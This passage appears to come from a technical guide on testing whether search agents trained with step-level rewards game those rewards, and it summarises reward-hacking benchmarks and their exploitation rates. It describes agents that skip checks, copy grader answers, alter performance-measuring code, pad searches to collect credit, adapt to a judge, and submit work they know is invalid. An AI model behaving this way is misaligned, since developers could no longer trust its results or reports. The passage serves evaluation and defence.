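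Removing a successful check will seldom change the answer, because the agent already had the right name, so planted errors are a fairer test of verification. The false facts should be ones that the model can't correct from memory, which makes *Titanic* a bad choice. Suppose each agent makes 200 attempts. The answer-only agent checks the false fact in 30 attempts and corrects it in 20, while the agent trained with the step-level reward checks it in 160 and corrects it in 24. The second agent checks more than five times as often but corrects only four more errors, so most of the added checks accomplish nothing. The developer could then look at which pages the agent consulted when it checked the fact but failed to correct it. If they were mostly copies of the false page, the agent chose its sources badly, and if they contradicted the false page, the agent ignored them.

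A second judge may disagree with the first from the start, so only a change in their disagreement during training is informative. Suppose the first judge labels 20% of calls redundant before training and 5% afterwards, while the second labels 22% and then 18%. The agent has probably adapted to the first judge. The second judge should come from a different model family, so that it is less likely to share the first one's weaknesses. It may still share some, so people should label some of the calls too.

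### Comparing agents at equal budgets

Longer responses (14,500 tokens against 5,500) may account for part of the Fathom reward's gain. Cutting off the agent that writes longer responses at 5,500 tokens would be unfair, because it has learned to search at length, and an agent in Zhao and colleagues' study did badly under a tighter limit than it had trained with.

A better comparison gives the answer-only agent more computation. Three of its attempts together use about 16,500 tokens, so the developer could let it answer each question three times and take the most common answer. If this matches the other agent's accuracy, the step-level reward has no advantage over repeated attempts. A stricter test adds the third run that Singh and colleagues left out. In that run, the agent earns a bonus for the number of calls it makes, and the developer tunes the bonus until the agent makes about as many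 calls as the one trained with labels.

Huang and colleagues came close to such a comparison, with almost equal numbers of searches, and their shuffled credit provides a further control.

### Sweeping the settings

A sweep should measure behaviour as well as accuracy. Wang, Xi and colleagues varied how sharply their rule concentrates credit on useful search rounds, from equal credit for every round to all the credit for the useful ones. Average accuracy at the five values was 29.9%, 29.7%, 30.6%, 30.5% and 31.4%. Accuracy tended to rise slightly, but they don't report how the searches changed, so we can't tell whether a sharper setting made more of the rounds useful.

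When raising C_S in a sweep of the Fathom settings, the developer should also count page queries, because a setting that merely makes every attempt longer doesn't control what its name suggests. The developer should change the novelty caps one at a time, since doubling both can leave the training signal unchanged. People or simple rules, rather than the judge, should do the counting, because changing B_v also changes which calls the judge labels redundant.

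### Questions that expose needless searching

To find questions that need no search, the developer can ask the model each question ten times without tools and keep those it always gets right. The Fathom reward doesn't penalize new calls in a correct attempt, so a high number of calls on these questions would be a predictable result of the formula, even if the agent hadn't learned to deceive the judge.

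One example of a question with no answer is who directed the film that Leonardo DiCaprio starred in during 1970, four years before he was born. A sensible agent would look up his filmography or date of birth and point out the mistake. An agent that has learned to collect credit from failed attempts might instead make about eight new searches and 16 new page queries, then stop. Because the caps produce these numbers, attempt counts clustered around them would be stronger evidence of this shortcut than a high average. If the agent were trained with different caps, the counts should cluster around the new limits.

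### Published tests for tool-using agents

The bait pages in the table follow the approach of recent benchmarks for reward hacking, which leave a shortcut within the agent's reach and record whether the agent takes it. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks from four families, such as analysing logs, building data pipelines and speeding up programs. Each family has six steps. Instead of doing the work honestly, the agents could skip required checks, copy answers from files meant for the grader, or alter the code that measured their performance. The benchmark used fixed rules to detect these shortcuts in the record of commands and files. It scored honesty separately from correctness because an agent can take a shortcut and still produce a correct answer.

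Exploitation rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying model as R1-Zero but relied less on reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning contributed to the exploitation, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Restricting access to files and verifying each step more strictly reduced the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in the number of tasks completed.

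Thaman also audited the detection rules by reading 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. Judge models can also detect exploits. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm on the clear cases and had no known misses, but many judges missed exploits on a problem with a faulty test.

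*BAITBENCH* (2026) found much more exploitation. It planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks and judged that seven leading agents had hacked the reward in 57.1% of runs. Instructions that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted work that they had recognised as invalid. The two benchmarks' rates probably differ because of how visible and tempting the shortcuts were, as well as which models were tested. Thaman's tasks also had no web access. Either rate is therefore weak evidence about a search agent, but the benchmark designs are easier to transfer.

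### What a clean result leaves open

An agent that takes no shortcuts on ordinary tasks may still take them on harder ones. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts available, so that a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The two Claude models that had taken no shortcuts on the original tasks took them in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases on the harder ones. Neither increase is statistically significant by itself, but the rate rose for all 13 models. A search agent should therefore be tested on questions at least as hard as those it will get in use.

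A test can also miss a rare shortcut if it includes too few attempts. If 300 attempts contain no shortcut, the true rate could still be about 1%. Calculator hacking occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4, so a developer would need to examine around 8,500 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Each test also covers only the shortcuts its designer thought of, and only at one point in the agent's training. In three of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second kind of empty answer had replaced the first by the end of training, although its exposure was low at the start. The agent therefore needs testing again whenever its training continues.
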